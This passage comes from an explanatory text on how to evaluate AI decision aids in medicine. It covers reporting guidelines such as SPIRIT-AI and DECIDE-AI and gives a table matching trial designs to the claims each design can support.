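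Two other guidelines cover earlier stages. SPIRIT-AI is for trial plans. *Coronary Computed Tomographic Angiography to Optimize the Diagnostic Yield of Invasive Angiography*, the plan for a Canadian trial of AI that helps choose heart tests, follows it. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, is for small early studies of AI decision aids in live use, in which researchers look for safety problems and watch how people use the aid before committing to a large trial.

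A complete checklist helps readers find weaknesses in a study's design, though it doesn't fix them. For the chest-pain trial, readers would need at least the model version, the share of patients for whom doctors opened the advice, the number of overrides, and the raw counts at each hospital. These guidelines come from medicine, but an evaluation of a risk score in court could report the same kinds of facts.

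### Which design fits which situation?

| Situation | Design | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| The software can switch the assistant on and off | Randomize patients or shifts | The effect of making it available, probably understated if doctors carry over what they learn |
| Doctors learn a lot from the assistant, and there are hundreds of them | Randomize doctors | The effect including what each doctor learns |
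| The assistant changes how a whole department works | Randomize hospitals, preferably dozens | The effect of the whole new arrangement |
| Everyone must keep access | Randomize encouragement | The effect for patients whose doctors use it because of the encouragement |
| More hospitals are waiting for it | Draw lots for the order of adoption | The effect of introducing it, if the analysis allows for changes over time |
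| It is in permanent use | Hide the advice for a small random share of patients | Whether a large benefit persists, and how much it still changes decisions |
| The supplier releases a new version | Randomize old and new versions | Which version is better, but not whether either is better than none |
| Every hospital in one region adopted it on the same date | Compare the change with hospitals elsewhere | The effect, if both sets of hospitals would otherwise have followed the same trend |
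| The advice changes at a fixed score | Compare patients just above and below the cut-off | The effect of the advice on patients near the cut-off |
| Doctors may be losing unaided skill | Test them without the assistant, alongside doctors who have never used it | Whether skill has declined, with most confidence if chance decided who got the assistant |
| Only surveys and usage logs exist | Describe use and collect complaints | How people use it and what annoys them, but not whether decisions improved |
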